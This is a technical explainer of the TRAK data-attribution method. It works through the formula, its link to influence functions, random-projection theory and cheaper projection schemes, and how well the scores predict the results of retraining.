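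The matrix ΦᵀΦ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and its inverse has rows (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3). Multiplying the query's gradient by the inverse gives (2/3, −1/3). Each training example's score is the dot product of this vector with the example's gradient, multiplied by the example's weight.

| Training example | Projected gradient | Plain dot product with query | Dot product after applying the inverse | Weight 1 − pᵢ | Score |
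|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.667 | 0.1 | 0.067 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 | −0.333 | 0.5 | −0.167 |
| C | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.333 | 0.4 | 0.133 |

Going by the plain dot products, A and C would matter equally and B would be irrelevant. The inverse matrix changes this by accounting for how a change in the parameters would affect the other training examples.

B's negative score comes from its interaction with C. The output on C depends on the sum of the two parameters. B raises the second parameter, which also raises the output on C. Fitting C partly offsets this increase by lowering the first parameter, the only one the query's output depends on.

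The inverse also separates A from C. C pushes both parameters equally, in the direction (1, 1). The training examples produce a curvature of 3 in that direction, the highest of any, and only 1 in the direction (1, −1). A's push is an equal mix of the two directions, so the inverse shrinks it less than C's.

The weights then reverse the order of A and C. The model already gives A's correct label a probability of 0.9, so A has little effect on the parameters. C has four times A's weight and gets twice its score.

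These numbers make the arithmetic easy, but they don't come from a fully trained logistic regression. If they came from one trained without regularisation, the training gradients multiplied by their weights would add up to zero, and so would the scores for any query. Here the scores add up to 0.033.

### The two terms that TRAK leaves out

The full Newton formula uses (ΦᵀRΦ)⁻¹ in place of (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹, where R is the diagonal matrix with entries pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). It also divides each score by one minus the example's leverage. Park and colleagues tested each part of the formula on CIFAR-2 with k = 2,000:

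| Version of the formula | Linear datamodeling score |
|---|---|
| TRAK's formula | 0.499 |
| With the leverage denominator | 0.499 |
| With R | 0.403 |
| With both R and the leverage denominator | 0.430 |
| Without the weights 1 − pᵢ | 0.391 |
| Without the inverse matrix | 0.056 |

Removing the inverse matrix leaves a measure of gradient similarity much like TracIn, and the scores lose nearly all their predictive power.

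The leverage denominator made no difference in TRAK's formula, and the size of the dataset helps explain why. The leverages add up to at most k, so with 10,000 training images their average is at most 0.2. A leverage of 0.2 makes the denominator 0.8, which raises a score by a quarter. If most examples get a similar increase, their relative scores hardly change.

Park and colleagues write in the main text that R also has little effect, but in their test, including it lowered the score by almost a fifth. They don't explain why. One likely reason is that a trained network fits most of its training examples with high confidence. An example's entry in R is 0.25 for a probability of 0.5 but only 0.001 for a probability of 0.999. With R included, the matrix therefore depends mainly on the few examples that the network fits badly, which could make its inverse unstable.

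Leaving out R also changes the scale. In the worked example, including R would give scores of 0.47, −1.15 and 0.96, which have the same signs and order but are about seven times as large. A TRAK score of 0.1 therefore doesn't mean that removing the example would lower the output by 0.1. The linear datamodeling score doesn't reflect this difference in scale because it depends only on ranks.

The Newton formula is itself an approximation, since it takes one step towards the new minimum instead of refitting the linear model. In a simulation, Tong and colleagues found that the effects from the formula were nearly indistinguishable from those of refitting.

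### The link to influence functions

You can also derive TRAK's formula from an influence function. For a two-class classifier, the loss on an example is log(1 + exp(−f)), where f is the logit of the correct class. The slope of this loss with respect to f is −(1 − p), and its curvature is p(1 − p). By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss on training example i is −(1 − pᵢ)gᵢ. The Gauss-Newton approximation to the Hessian is

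sum over j of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) gⱼgⱼᵀ.

When we substitute both into the influence formula −∇f(z; θ)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(zᵢ; θ), the minus signs cancel and we get the Newton formula without its leverage denominator. Projecting the gradients and replacing every pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) with 1 then gives TRAK's formula.

A single-model TRAK score is therefore a simplified influence function. Its curvature matrix has no negative eigenvalues, which are one of the main problems with the full Hessian. Park and colleagues say it needs no regularisation beyond what the projection provides, whereas influence functions in practice need damping. The matrix is also small enough to invert directly, without an iterative solver such as LiSSA. But the score describes a small change around one set of trained parameters, so Bae and colleagues' explanations for why influence functions fail to predict retraining apply to it too.

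### Classifiers with many classes

A classifier with c classes has c logits, and earlier work handled this by splitting the problem into c² two-class problems. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, that would mean a million of them. TRAK uses a single output instead, the log-odds of the correct class:

f(z; θ) = log(p/(1 − p)).

This works because exp(−f) equals (1 − p)/p, so 1 + exp(−f) equals 1/p, and

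log(1 + exp(−f)) = −log p.

The right-hand side is the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classifiers. The left-hand side is the loss of a logistic regression with logit f in which every example has the label +1. Training a classifier with any number of classes therefore has the same form as training one logistic regression to predict whether the model is right, so the remaining steps of TRAK need no changes.

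For example, suppose the logits for three classes are 2, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. The model gives it a probability of 0.665, so the log-odds are 0.69. The cross-entropy loss is −log 0.665 = 0.41, which equals log(1 + exp(−0.69)). Increasing either wrong class's logit lowers the log-odds. Ilyas and colleagues' margin, which subtracts only the highest wrong logit from the correct one, would be 1 here. Park and colleagues regard it as an approximation to the log-odds.

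The choice of output function can be seen as a decision about how much of the model to linearise. Using the loss linearises too much, because the loss is a strongly curved function of the log-odds. Linearising nothing leaves the Newton step to handle all the curvature, which is essentially what an ordinary influence function does. The log-odds are a compromise, and both experiments and theory suggest that adding up the contributions of individual training examples predicts them well.

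### CLIP and masked language models

The same approach works for other models whose training amounts to classification. CLIP is a training method that teaches a model to match images with their captions. For each batch of image-caption pairs, the model computes a similarity Sᵢⱼ between image i and caption j. Let p₁ be the probability of choosing the right caption for image i from the batch, and p₂ the probability of choosing the right image for caption i. The loss is −log p₁ − log p₂, the sum of two classification losses. Park and colleagues therefore add the two log-odds:

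f = −log(sum over j ≠ i of exp(Sᵢⱼ − Sᵢᵢ)) − log(sum over j ≠ i of exp(Sⱼᵢ − Sᵢᵢ)).

The output is high when the matching pair is much more similar than the alternatives.

Unlike ordinary class probabilities, p₁ and p₂ depend on which other pairs are in the comparison. TRAK's example code draws a random sample of pairs for the comparison. A training example's weight must also combine the two probabilities, and TRAK's CLIP tutorial uses one minus their average. This weight reproduces the gradient of the loss exactly only when p₁ and p₂ are equal. It is an approximation when, for example, the model assigns a high probability to the right caption but a low probability to the right image.

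In masked language modelling, a model fills in missing words from the surrounding text. Given "__ is the capital of France", it should predict "Paris". Each missing token is a classification problem with one class for every token in the vocabulary. Park and colleagues compute the log-odds of the correct token at each masked position, given the rest of the passage, and add them up:

f(z; θ) = sum over masked tokens of log(p/(1 − p)).

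TRAK can also handle other tasks if the loss is a convex function of the chosen output, meaning that it never curves downwards. The weight 1 − pᵢ then becomes the negative of the slope of the loss with respect to the output. For a regression with target y and loss (f − y)², the weight is 2(y − f), so examples that the model fits badly still count for more. According to the TRAK documentation, a user can add a new task by writing only two functions, one for the output and one for this slope.

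### Averaging over models

Suppose two training runs on the same data give a test image log-odds of 2.0 and 0.5. No set of attribution scores can account for the difference of 1.5, because adding up the training examples' scores gives the same prediction for both runs. The difference comes from the random seed, which determines the random choices made in training.

Attribution scores from single models are also affected by this randomness. *f-INE* (2025) reports that existing methods give inconsistent scores across seeds, and warns that removing the highest-ranked examples may not change the next model predictably.

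A model's output averaged over many seeds depends on the data and the training procedure but not on any particular seed, so it can be attributed to training examples. If the seeds' effects on a score are independent, averaging the score over M models divides the standard deviation of those effects by √M, so 100 models reduce it to a tenth.

Averaging over many retraining runs can reveal effects hidden by this noise. Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed single examples from a small regression dataset and compared the predicted outputs with those of retrained models. The correlation approached 0.9 once they averaged over hundreds of seeds. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a similar test for GPT-2 small that removed 50 training examples one at a time. For each of 50 seeds, the test included one run on all the data and 50 runs that each left out a different example, for 2,550 runs in total. The remaining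 data stayed in the same order, so that removing an example didn't also shuffle the later batches.

TRAK averages its scores as follows:

τ(z, S) = [average over m of φₘ(z)ᵀ(ΦₘᵀΦₘ)⁻¹Φₘᵀ] × [average over m of Qₘ].

Quantities with the subscript m come from model m. TRAK draws a new projection matrix for each model, so averaging over models also reduces the noise from projection. Park and colleagues got a linear datamodeling score of 0.096 on CIFAR-2 with one model and 0.516 with 100. Training the extra models takes most of the computation, though checkpoints from the same run can replace some of them.

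TRAK averages the weights across models, averages the rest of the formula separately, and then multiplies the two averages. Suppose an example has weights of 0.1 and 0.5 under two models, and the rest of the formula gives 1 and 3. Averaging the two models' scores, 0.1 and 1.5, gives 0.8, while multiplying the separate averages gives 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. Tong and colleagues point out that this bias generally remains no matter how many models are added. Still, averaging separately raised the linear datamodeling score on CIFAR-2 from 0.416 to 0.499. Park and colleagues say they do it mainly for numerical stability.

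Averaging the kernels first and computing one set of attribution scores from the average works much worse, with a score of 0.120. Park and colleagues conclude that a collection of separate linear models describes the network better than a single linear model with an averaged kernel.

TRAK trains each of its models on a random subset of the data, such as half of it. This is meant to help capture the influence of duplicates, which leave-one-out effects tend to miss. If the training set contains two copies of an image, a random half that contains one will leave out the other about half the time, so each copy's average effect over many subsets is larger than its leave-one-out effect. This helps much less when fifty documents state the same fact, because a random half still contains about 25 of them.

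Using subsets also brings TRAK closer to datamodels. The Newton formula strictly applies only to examples the model trained on, but Park and colleagues use every model to score the whole training set because this gave slightly better results.

The averaged scores describe what the training procedure typically does with the data. An engineer can't use them to explain a mistake that a deployed model makes but most retrained copies don't.

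### Setting small scores to zero

The last step is soft-thresholding, a standard way to remove noise when most of the true values are close to zero. It moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount λ and stops at zero:

- a score above λ becomes τᵢ − λ;
- a score below −λ becomes τᵢ + λ;
- any other score becomes 0.

With λ = 0.1, the scores in the worked example change from 0.067, −0.167 and 0.133 to 0, −0.067 and 0.033.

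TRAK then sets small scores to zero. Otherwise, thousands of tiny errors can add up when we use the scores to predict the effect of removing a large group of training examples. This step assumes that each output depends on only a small part of the training set, as Ilyas and colleagues found for image classifiers.

Park and colleagues choose λ separately for each test example so that a fixed number of scores remain nonzero. For CIFAR-10, they try several numbers and use the one whose scores best predict the outputs of the models they have already trained. For ImageNet, they keep 1,000 scores because each class has about 1,300 training images on average.

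Soft-thresholding improved results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not on the two-class tasks, CIFAR-2 and QNLI. Park and colleagues suggest that this is because each output depends on a smaller share of the training examples when there are more classes. When an output depends on many examples that each have a small effect, soft-thresholding can remove real effects along with noise. A score of zero therefore doesn't show that an example had no effect.

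## What does the random projection save and what does it lose?

For a language model with a billion parameters, each training document's gradient has a billion entries. Storing the gradients of a million documents at two bytes per entry would take 2 petabytes. TRAK's random projection shortens each gradient to k numbers. With k = 4,096, the million projected gradients take 8.2 gigabytes, which fits in a laptop's memory.

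Projection also shrinks the matrix that TRAK inverts, and by even more, from a billion rows and columns to 4,096 of each. The smaller matrix has about 17 million entries, and a computer can invert it in seconds.

Projection reduces the storage needed for each model, but the total still grows with the number of models. For ImageNet, Park and colleagues used k = 15,000, so at two bytes per number the projected gradients of 1.2 million images take 36 gigabytes for one model and 3.6 terabytes for 100 models. Projection also doesn't save the work of computing the gradients.

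### The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma

The usual justification for random projection is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, published in 1984. For any n points and any tolerance ε between 0 and 1, the lemma guarantees a linear map to k dimensions, with k proportional to log(n)/ε², that changes the squared distance between each pair of points by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. A random matrix scaled by 1/√k has this property with high probability.

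The original number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula, so a model with a trillion parameters needs no larger k than one with a million. The number of points matters only through its logarithm, while the tolerance matters a great deal. In a standard version of the lemma with explicit constants, k = 4 ln(n)/(ε²/2 − ε³/3) is enough:

| Points | Tolerance | Sufficient k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10% | about 11,800 |
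| 1 billion | 10% | about 17,800 |
| 1 million | 5% | about 45,700 |

For a million points, k = 4,096 corresponds to a tolerance of about 17.5 per cent.

A map that preserves lengths also approximately preserves dot products, because g · g′ = (‖g + g′‖² − ‖g − g′‖²)/4. The error depends on the lengths of the gradients and can be large compared with the dot product itself, so projection preserves strong similarities much better than weak ones. For two gradients of length 1 and a matrix of normal random entries, the projected dot product has a standard deviation of √((1 + c²)/k), where c is the true dot product. At k = 4,096, this is about 0.017 when c is 0.5, or 3 or 4 per cent of the true value. When c is 0.005, the standard deviation is 0.016, about three times the true value.

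This is enough for TracIn, which uses only dot products between gradients. When Park and colleagues tested TracIn, they projected the gradients to between 500 and 1,000 dimensions because the method was intractable without projection.

### Generating the projection matrix as needed

The projection matrix has one row per parameter and k columns, so it is often too large to store. For a model with 300 million weights and k = 1,024, Park and colleagues put its size at over 1 terabyte. For the billion-parameter model with k = 4,096, it would be 16 terabytes at four bytes per entry.

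One solution is to generate a block of columns at a time, use it and discard it. This solves the storage problem but is slow, because the graphics processor (GPU) has to write every random number to its main memory and read it back, so it spends most of its time moving data instead of multiplying.

TRAK's GPU code never stores the matrix. It works as follows:

1. Split each gradient into about 100 blocks, which the GPU can project in parallel.
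2. Generate each entry of the matrix from a pseudorandom formula at the moment the multiplication needs it, recomputing some entries instead of saving them.
3. Use each generated entry for every gradient in the batch.
4. Add up the results from the blocks to get the k projected numbers.

Only the gradients and the final results then pass through the GPU's main memory. The pseudorandom formula also gives the same matrix on every run. TRAK must project the training examples and the queries with the same matrix, or their dot products would be meaningless. The matrix entries can be normally distributed, or they can be +1 or −1 with equal probability.

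On Park and colleagues' hardware, this code was over 200 times as fast as generating the matrix in blocks. Its running time grew little as k increased to 80,000.

### Why preserving dot products is not enough

Park and colleagues justify the projection using the neural tangent kernel. If the kernel stays constant, it determines how the outputs change during training, so a projection that preserves the dot products between gradients also approximately preserves the course of training.

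But TRAK's scores also involve an inverse matrix. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) points out that projection changes the matrix before TRAK inverts it, and that the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma doesn't limit how much this changes the result.

Suppose there are two training examples, A with the gradient (1, 0.1) and B with the gradient (1, −0.1). The gradients are almost the same, and their dot products are A · A = B · B = 1.01 and A · B = 0.99. The matrix GᵀG, where the rows of G are the two gradients, has 2 and 0.02 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its inverse has 0.5 and 50. Now take A as the query and ignore the weights 1 − pᵢ. The scores are

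- for A: 0.5 × 1 × 1 + 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1;
- for B: 0.5 × 1 × 1 + 50 × 0.1 × (−0.1) = 0.

If we project both gradients to one dimension by keeping only the first entry, both become 1. The matrix becomes the single number 2, and both scores are 0.5. Although every dot product is within about 1 per cent of its original value, the difference between the scores has disappeared. This happens because A and B differ only in the discarded direction, which has very little curvature. Before the projection, the inverse multiplied the component in that direction by 50.

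Hu and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. Without regularisation, the projected scores are exact for all training gradients only if k is at least the rank of the matrix, which is the number of independent directions that the gradients span. For any smaller k, there is no general bound on the relative error. In a large network the gradients of n training examples usually span n directions, so exact scores would require k to be at least n. Park and colleagues used much smaller values:

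| Dataset | Training examples | k | k as a share of the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 40% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 20,000 | 40% |
| QNLI | 50,000 | 4,000 | 8% |
| ImageNet | 1.2 million | 15,000 | 1.3% |
| FTRACE-TREx (facts for language models) | 1.56 million | 4,000 | 0.3% |

Exact scores wouldn't necessarily be better, though. Whenever the n training gradients are linearly independent, the exact formula without the weights gives each training example a score of 1 for its own output and 0 for every other training example's, because the linear model has enough parameters to fit each example separately. In the example above, B gets a score of 0 for A even though the two are nearly identical. The projected scores of 0.5 each are arguably more sensible, since they reflect how similar A and B are.

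### Strong and weak influences

Tong and colleagues derived the size of the error from each of TRAK's approximations, both for strong influences (a training example's effect on its own output) and for weak ones (its effect on an unrelated test point). Let n be the number of training examples, d the number of parameters, and ‖β*‖ the length of the parameter vector that generated the data. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the sizes are as follows:

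| Quantity | Strong influence | Weak influence |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | ‖β*‖²/n | ‖β*‖/n |
| Error from linearising the model | ‖β*‖²/n | ‖β*‖/n |
| Error from the leave-one-out formula | ‖β*‖²/n^1.5 | ‖β*‖/n^1.5 |
| Score after projection | (‖β*‖²/n) × (k/d) | (‖β*‖/n) × √(k/d) |

The error from the leave-one-out formula is smaller than the true effect by a factor of √n, so with 10,000 training examples it is about a hundredth of the effect.

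Projection shrinks strong influences more than weak ones. To see why, suppose the training loss has the same curvature in every direction. TRAK's formula then amounts to projecting two d-dimensional gradients onto a random k-dimensional subspace and taking their dot product. On average, the subspace keeps k/d of a gradient's squared length, so a gradient's dot product with itself falls to k/d of its original value. The dot product of two unrelated gradients is a sum of positive and negative terms that mostly cancel, and its typical size is proportional to the square root of the number of terms. Going from d terms to k therefore shrinks it only to √(k/d) of its original value.

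With k equal to 1 per cent of d, for example, strong scores fall to about 1 per cent of their original size and weak scores to about 10 per cent. The ratio of strong to weak scores is ‖β*‖√(k/d), which is large only if

k ≫ d/‖β*‖².

If k is too small, an influential training example can get a score no larger than an irrelevant one.

This happened in Tong and colleagues' three-class simulation when they reduced k. The table shows the ratio of the 5th percentile of the strong influences to the 95th percentile of the weak ones. When the ratio is above 1, nearly all strong influences are larger than nearly all weak ones.

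| Version | Strong, 5th percentile | Weak, 95th percentile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effects | 0.111 | 0.067 | 1.66 |
| Linear model | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| With the leave-one-out formula | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| k = 150 | 0.135 | 0.096 | 1.42 |
| k = 100 | 0.081 | 0.073 | 1.11 |
| k = 50 | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.89 |
| k = 20 | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.42 |

Halving k from 100 to 50 roughly halves the strong influences, as the theory predicts, while the weak ones fall by only about a third. At k = 20, many strong influences are smaller than the largest weak ones, but the very strongest are still visible. The 95th percentile of the strong influences is 3.9 times that of the weak ones, compared with 9.1 times for the true effects.

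The simulation also shows that the condition on k is only a rough guide. Here ‖β*‖² is 100, so d/‖β*‖² is 2. A k of 20 is ten times that, but the ratio is still well below 1. Of the values of k tested, only 100 and 150 gave a ratio above 1, and both are at least half the number of parameters.

Random projection distorts the order of the scores more than their separation. Tong and colleagues trained a linear classifier with 1,800 parameters on CIFAR-10. For each of 100 test images, they ranked 100 training images by their true effect and compared that ranking with TRAK's.

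| Version | Test images with the correct top training image | Average overlap of the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out formula, no projection | 75 of 100 | 77% |
| k = 1,350 | 68 of 100 | 58% |
| k = 900 | 44 of 100 | 47% |
| k = 450 | 26 of 100 | 34% |
| Random ranking | 1 of 100 | 10% |

No version got the full top ten in the right order for any test image. Even at k = 450, the rankings are much better than chance, but the top-ranked image is usually the wrong one. The classifier was very simple, with a test accuracy of about 39 per cent, so these percentages may not carry over to deep networks.

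Averaging over models, each with its own projection, makes the errors in the weak scores partly cancel while the strong scores stay the same size. Averaging the scores from M independent models directly relaxes the condition to Mk ≫ d/‖β*‖², so ten models with k = 1,000 satisfy it as well as one with k = 10,000. TRAK averages the weights separately, which introduces bias, but Tong and colleagues argue that this bias doesn't remove the gap between strong and weak influences. Setting small scores to zero can widen the gap further, because a suitable threshold removes most of the weak scores.

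### Why very small projections can still work

In practice k/d is far smaller than in these tests. For mT5-small, a language model with 300 million parameters, Park and colleagues used k = 4,000, or one dimension for every 75,000 parameters. The theory predicts that this projection reduces the ratio of strong to weak influences by a factor of about 270 for a single model. If the theory were complete, TRAK's scores for large networks would contain very little information, but they do predict the results of retraining to some extent.

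This is probably because large networks don't satisfy the theory's assumptions. The proofs require more training examples than parameters, but mT5-small had about 190 times as many parameters as training examples. The proofs also assume that curvature is similar in every direction. In real networks, a few directions usually have most of the curvature. The number of directions that matter can then be much smaller than d, so a modest k may capture them.

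Tong and colleagues also outline a version for models with more parameters than examples, which adds a regularisation term to make the matrix invertible. The factors k/d and √(k/d) still appear if the curvature is similar in every direction. So having more parameters than examples doesn't by itself explain why small projections work, and uneven curvature is probably the more important reason.

Park and colleagues tested the effect of k on CIFAR-2, using 10 to 100 models. As k increased, the linear datamodeling score rose and then fell. The best k was larger when they averaged over more models.

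We would expect the rise from the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, since a larger k gives more accurate dot products. The fall is harder to explain if the projection only adds error. Park and colleagues suggest that projection also acts as regularisation, as it does in regression on compressed features. With fewer dimensions, the linear model can't fit each training example separately, so it spreads credit across similar examples. Increasing k removes this restriction and makes the scores noisier. Averaging over more models reduces the noise, which would explain why the best k increases with the number of models.

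On CIFAR-10, two separate tests with 100 models gave a linear datamodeling score of 0.308 at k = 1,000 and 0.355 at k = 4,000. Quadrupling the storage improved the score by about 15 per cent, but a further increase might not help.

### Projection with explicit regularisation

If a small k works partly because it regularises the scores, it makes sense to add regularisation directly and choose k separately. The usual choice is damping (ridge regularisation), where λ is the amount of damping.

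Hu and colleagues show that with regularisation, the required k depends on the effective dimension instead of the rank:

effective dimension = sum over j of cⱼ/(cⱼ + λ),

where the cⱼ are the matrix's eigenvalues, its curvatures in independent directions. A direction with a curvature much larger than λ adds almost 1 to the sum, and a direction with a curvature much smaller than λ adds almost nothing. The effective dimension therefore counts roughly how many directions have a curvature above λ.

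In the example with A and B, the curvatures are 2 and 0.02. Setting λ = 0.2 gives an effective dimension of 2/2.2 + 0.02/0.22 = 1, compared with a rank of 2. These are the scores for the query A:

| Scores for the query A | Training example A | Training example B |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation, no projection | 1 | 0 |
| No regularisation, projected | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| λ = 0.2, no projection | 0.5 | 0.41 |
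| λ = 0.2, projected | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The largest projection error falls from 0.5 to about 0.05. Projection still loses the direction in which A and B differ, but regularisation has already made that direction almost irrelevant.

The theorem says that the error is at most ε times a measure of the two gradients' size if k is at least proportional to

(effective dimension + log(1/δ))/ε²,

where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. It covers normal, ±1 and sparse random matrices. For normal matrices, Hu and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no smaller order of k is enough.

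This guarantee covers gradients in the directions that the training gradients span. A new query's gradient usually also has a component outside those directions. Without projection, this component doesn't affect the scores. Projection mixes directions, so the component can change the scores. Suppose A and B have a third entry of 0, the query is (1, 0.1, 5), and the projection computes the first entry plus 0.2 times the third. A and B still become 1, but the query becomes 2 instead of 1, which doubles its scores.

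Hu and colleagues prove that this leakage shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, but their guarantee again requires k to be at least proportional to the rank, even with regularisation. In their experiments the leakage fell quickly as k grew, so this requirement may be stricter than necessary.

The experiments used two models trained on MNIST digits and a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-2, each with 5,000 training examples. The curvatures fell off quickly, so the effective dimension was often far below the maximum rank of 5,000. Once k reached roughly the effective dimension, the error began to fall as the theory predicts.

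A large λ makes projection more accurate but doesn't always make the scores more useful. It also suppresses the curvature information that separates the inverse formula from plain gradient similarity. The linear datamodeling score was usually highest at an intermediate λ. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the two settings in order:

1. Use a large k and a small validation set to find the λ that gives the best linear datamodeling score or other measure of usefulness.
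2. Keep that λ and increase k until it is 10 to 100 times the effective dimension.

With an effective dimension of 200, this would mean a k between 2,000 and 20,000, which is close to the range TRAK's users already choose. But the user now has a reason for the choice and can check it. The procedure still needs retrained models for validation, and the evidence comes from small models. The theory also covers only how close the projected scores are to the unprojected ones, not how well either predicts retraining.

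### Cheaper projections for large models

Projecting a gradient can take more arithmetic than computing it. TRAK's GPU code avoids storing the projection matrix but still multiplies every gradient entry by k random numbers. For a billion parameters and k = 4,096, this takes about 8 trillion operations per document. Computing the gradient takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, or 6 trillion for a document of 1,000 tokens.

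Choe and colleagues introduced a cheaper projection in 2024 with a method called LoGra, which uses the structure of a network's layers. The gradient of a linear layer forms a matrix G, with one row per output and one column per input. Instead of flattening G into a long list and multiplying it by one huge random matrix, the method multiplies it by a small random matrix on each side:

projected gradient = P_E G P_Aᵀ.

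P_A reduces the input dimension of a layer's gradient, and P_E reduces the output dimension. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, each matrix can reduce 4,096 dimensions to 64, so the projected gradient has 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers. The two matrices together have about half a million entries, whereas a single dense projection matrix would have 69 billion.

A program can get the projected gradient without computing G. For each token, the layer's gradient is the product of a column of output gradients and a row of inputs, so the program can project the column and the row first, multiply the two shorter vectors, and sum over the tokens.

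The same structure simplifies the curvature. K-FAC, a common approximation to the Hessian, represents each layer's curvature with one matrix for the inputs and one for the output gradients. P_A and P_E can shrink these two matrices separately.

However, two small projections need more dimensions than one dense projection for the same accuracy. Hu and colleagues show that the total number of dimensions k needed for an error of ε grows in proportion to 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε², so halving the error takes about 16 times as many dimensions instead of four. They prove that this many is enough when the curvature also has the two-part structure, and argue that the method itself requires the extra dimensions because each small projection has to be accurate on its own. A layer-wise projection is therefore most useful when a dense one would be too slow or too large, and less useful when the user needs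 very accurate scores.

*GraSS* (2025) takes advantage of zeros in the gradients instead. Many networks use an activation function called ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. When ReLU sets a unit's output to zero, small changes in that unit's incoming weights don't affect the loss, so the gradients for those weights are also zero. If half of a layer's inputs are zero and half of its units are inactive for a given example, three quarters of the entries in that example's gradient matrix are zero.

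A dense projection can't benefit much from these zeros. *GraSS* therefore uses a sparse Johnson-Lindenstrauss transform, in which most entries of the projection matrix are also zero. In a version with two nonzero entries per parameter, the program adds or subtracts each gradient entry at two randomly chosen positions among the k outputs. It can skip any gradient entry that is zero. The method also discards part of each gradient before projecting it, and has a variant called FactGraSS.

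These are the costs of projecting one example's gradient for the layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs down to 4,096 numbers:

| Projection | Nonzero random entries | Multiplications or additions |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 69 billion | 69 billion |
| Layer-wise, 64 × 64 | 0.5 million | 1.1 billion |
| Sparse, two entries per parameter | 34 million | 34 million |
| Sparse, with three quarters of the gradient zero | 8 million used | 8 million |

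The real differences in speed are probably smaller than the differences in these counts, because GPUs are much more efficient at dense matrix multiplication than at adding numbers to scattered positions in memory. Skipping zeros also saves less in many language models, because they use smooth activation functions that rarely output an exact zero. Their gradients therefore have far fewer zeros to skip unless the method first discards small entries, which adds another approximation.

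## How well do the scores predict the result of retraining?

TRAK's scores predict the results of retraining much better than earlier low-compute methods do, but they leave most of the variation between retrained models unexplained. Some newer methods do better, and one predicts the results almost perfectly when only a small part of the training data changes.

### The main test

Park and colleagues compared attribution methods on CIFAR-2, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and QNLI. For each task, they drew 100 random halves of the training set, trained five models on each half and averaged the five outputs. They calculated the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between these averages and the sums of the attribution scores for each half, and averaged it over 2,000 test examples. The table shows each method's LDS, the number of models it used and its running time on one A100 GPU.

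| Task | TRAK | TracIn | Influence functions | Datamodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 0.203 (5 models, 3 min) | 0.056 (100 models, 100 min) | not reported | 0.162 (1,000 models, 500 min) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.271 (20 models, 20 min) | 0.056 (20 models, 60 min) | 0.037 (1 model, 20,000 min) | 0.199 (5,000 models, 2,500 min) |
| QNLI | 0.416 (10 models, 640 min) | 0.077 (1 model, 284 min) | 0.114 (1 model, 18,000 min) | 0.344 (20,000 models, 176,000 min) |
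| ImageNet | 0.188 (100 models, 2,920 min) | 0.008 (1 model, 76 min) | 0.037 (20 models, over 100,000 min) | 0.145 (30,000 models, 525,000 min) |

Park and colleagues estimate that TRAK matches datamodels in less than a hundredth of the computation time, on average. In the table, datamodels took between 125 and 275 times as long as TRAK and still had a lower LDS. But datamodels improve with more training runs, and with enough runs they outperform TRAK. TRAK therefore saves time when a moderate LDS is enough. TRAK also improves with more models, and with 100 models its LDS on CIFAR-2 was more than twice the figure in the table.

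Park and colleagues tested a weak version of influence functions, which used gradients from only the last layer because the LiSSA solver diverged or ran out of memory with more layers. It was also so slow that they scored only 50 to 100 test examples and extrapolated the running time. The low scores therefore don't show that influence functions in general predict retraining badly.

LDS tests sums of scores. To check individual scores, Park and colleagues compared them with datamodel weights for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, counting only the training images with a nonzero weight. The average rank correlation was 0.26 for TRAK with 100 models, 0.19 for TRAK with 20, 0.03 for influence functions, and 0.00 for TracIn. TRAK's scores contain information that those of influence functions and TracIn lack, but 0.26 is a weak correlation, so ranking training images by TRAK score often gives a different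 order from ranking them by datamodel weight.

### Shorter training and fewer runs

Training 100 models can take far longer than computing their gradients, so Park and colleagues tested two ways to save training time on CIFAR-10. One was to stop training early. With 100 models and k = 1,000, the LDS rose quickly over the first epochs (passes through the training data) and then levelled off:

| Epochs | LDS | Share of the 25-epoch LDS |
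|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 32% |
| 5 | 0.204 | 66% |
| 10 | 0.265 | 86% |
| 15 | 0.293 | 95% |
| 25 | 0.308 | 100% |

Stopping after 15 epochs saves 40 per cent of the training and loses only 5 per cent of the LDS.

TRAK can also use several checkpoints from each training run. With k = 4,000 and 100 checkpoints in total, the LDS was 0.329 with checkpoints from five runs, 0.350 with ten runs and 0.355 with 100 separate models. Five runs therefore achieved 93 per cent of the LDS of 100 separate models with a twentieth of the training. The program still has to compute and project gradients for all 100 checkpoints.

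Vary and colleagues give a formula for the benefit of averaging more models. If ρ is the correlation that an unlimited number of models would reach, then averaging the scores from E models gives a correlation of about

ρ/√(1 + c/E),

where c is the variance of the noise in one model's scores divided by the variance of the signal. Fitting the formula to TRAK's CIFAR-2 results for one model (0.096) and 100 models (0.516) gives c ≈ 38 and predicts an LDS of 0.205 for five models. The measured value was 0.203. The same fit gives a limit of about 0.61, so 100 models already achieve about 85 per cent of what averaging can offer. The close match is somewhat surprising, since TRAK averages its weights separately instead of simply averaging the scores.

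### What a correlation of this size tells a user

Under the normal approximation that Vary and colleagues tested, TRAK's results correspond to these shares of explained variation and these chances of putting two random subsets in the right order:

| TRAK result | LDS | Variation explained | Correct order for two random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 100 models | 0.188 | 4% | 56% |
| CIFAR-10, 20 models | 0.271 | 8% | 59% |
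| CIFAR-10, 100 models | 0.413 | 18% | 64% |
| QNLI, 100 models | 0.589 | 37% | 71% |

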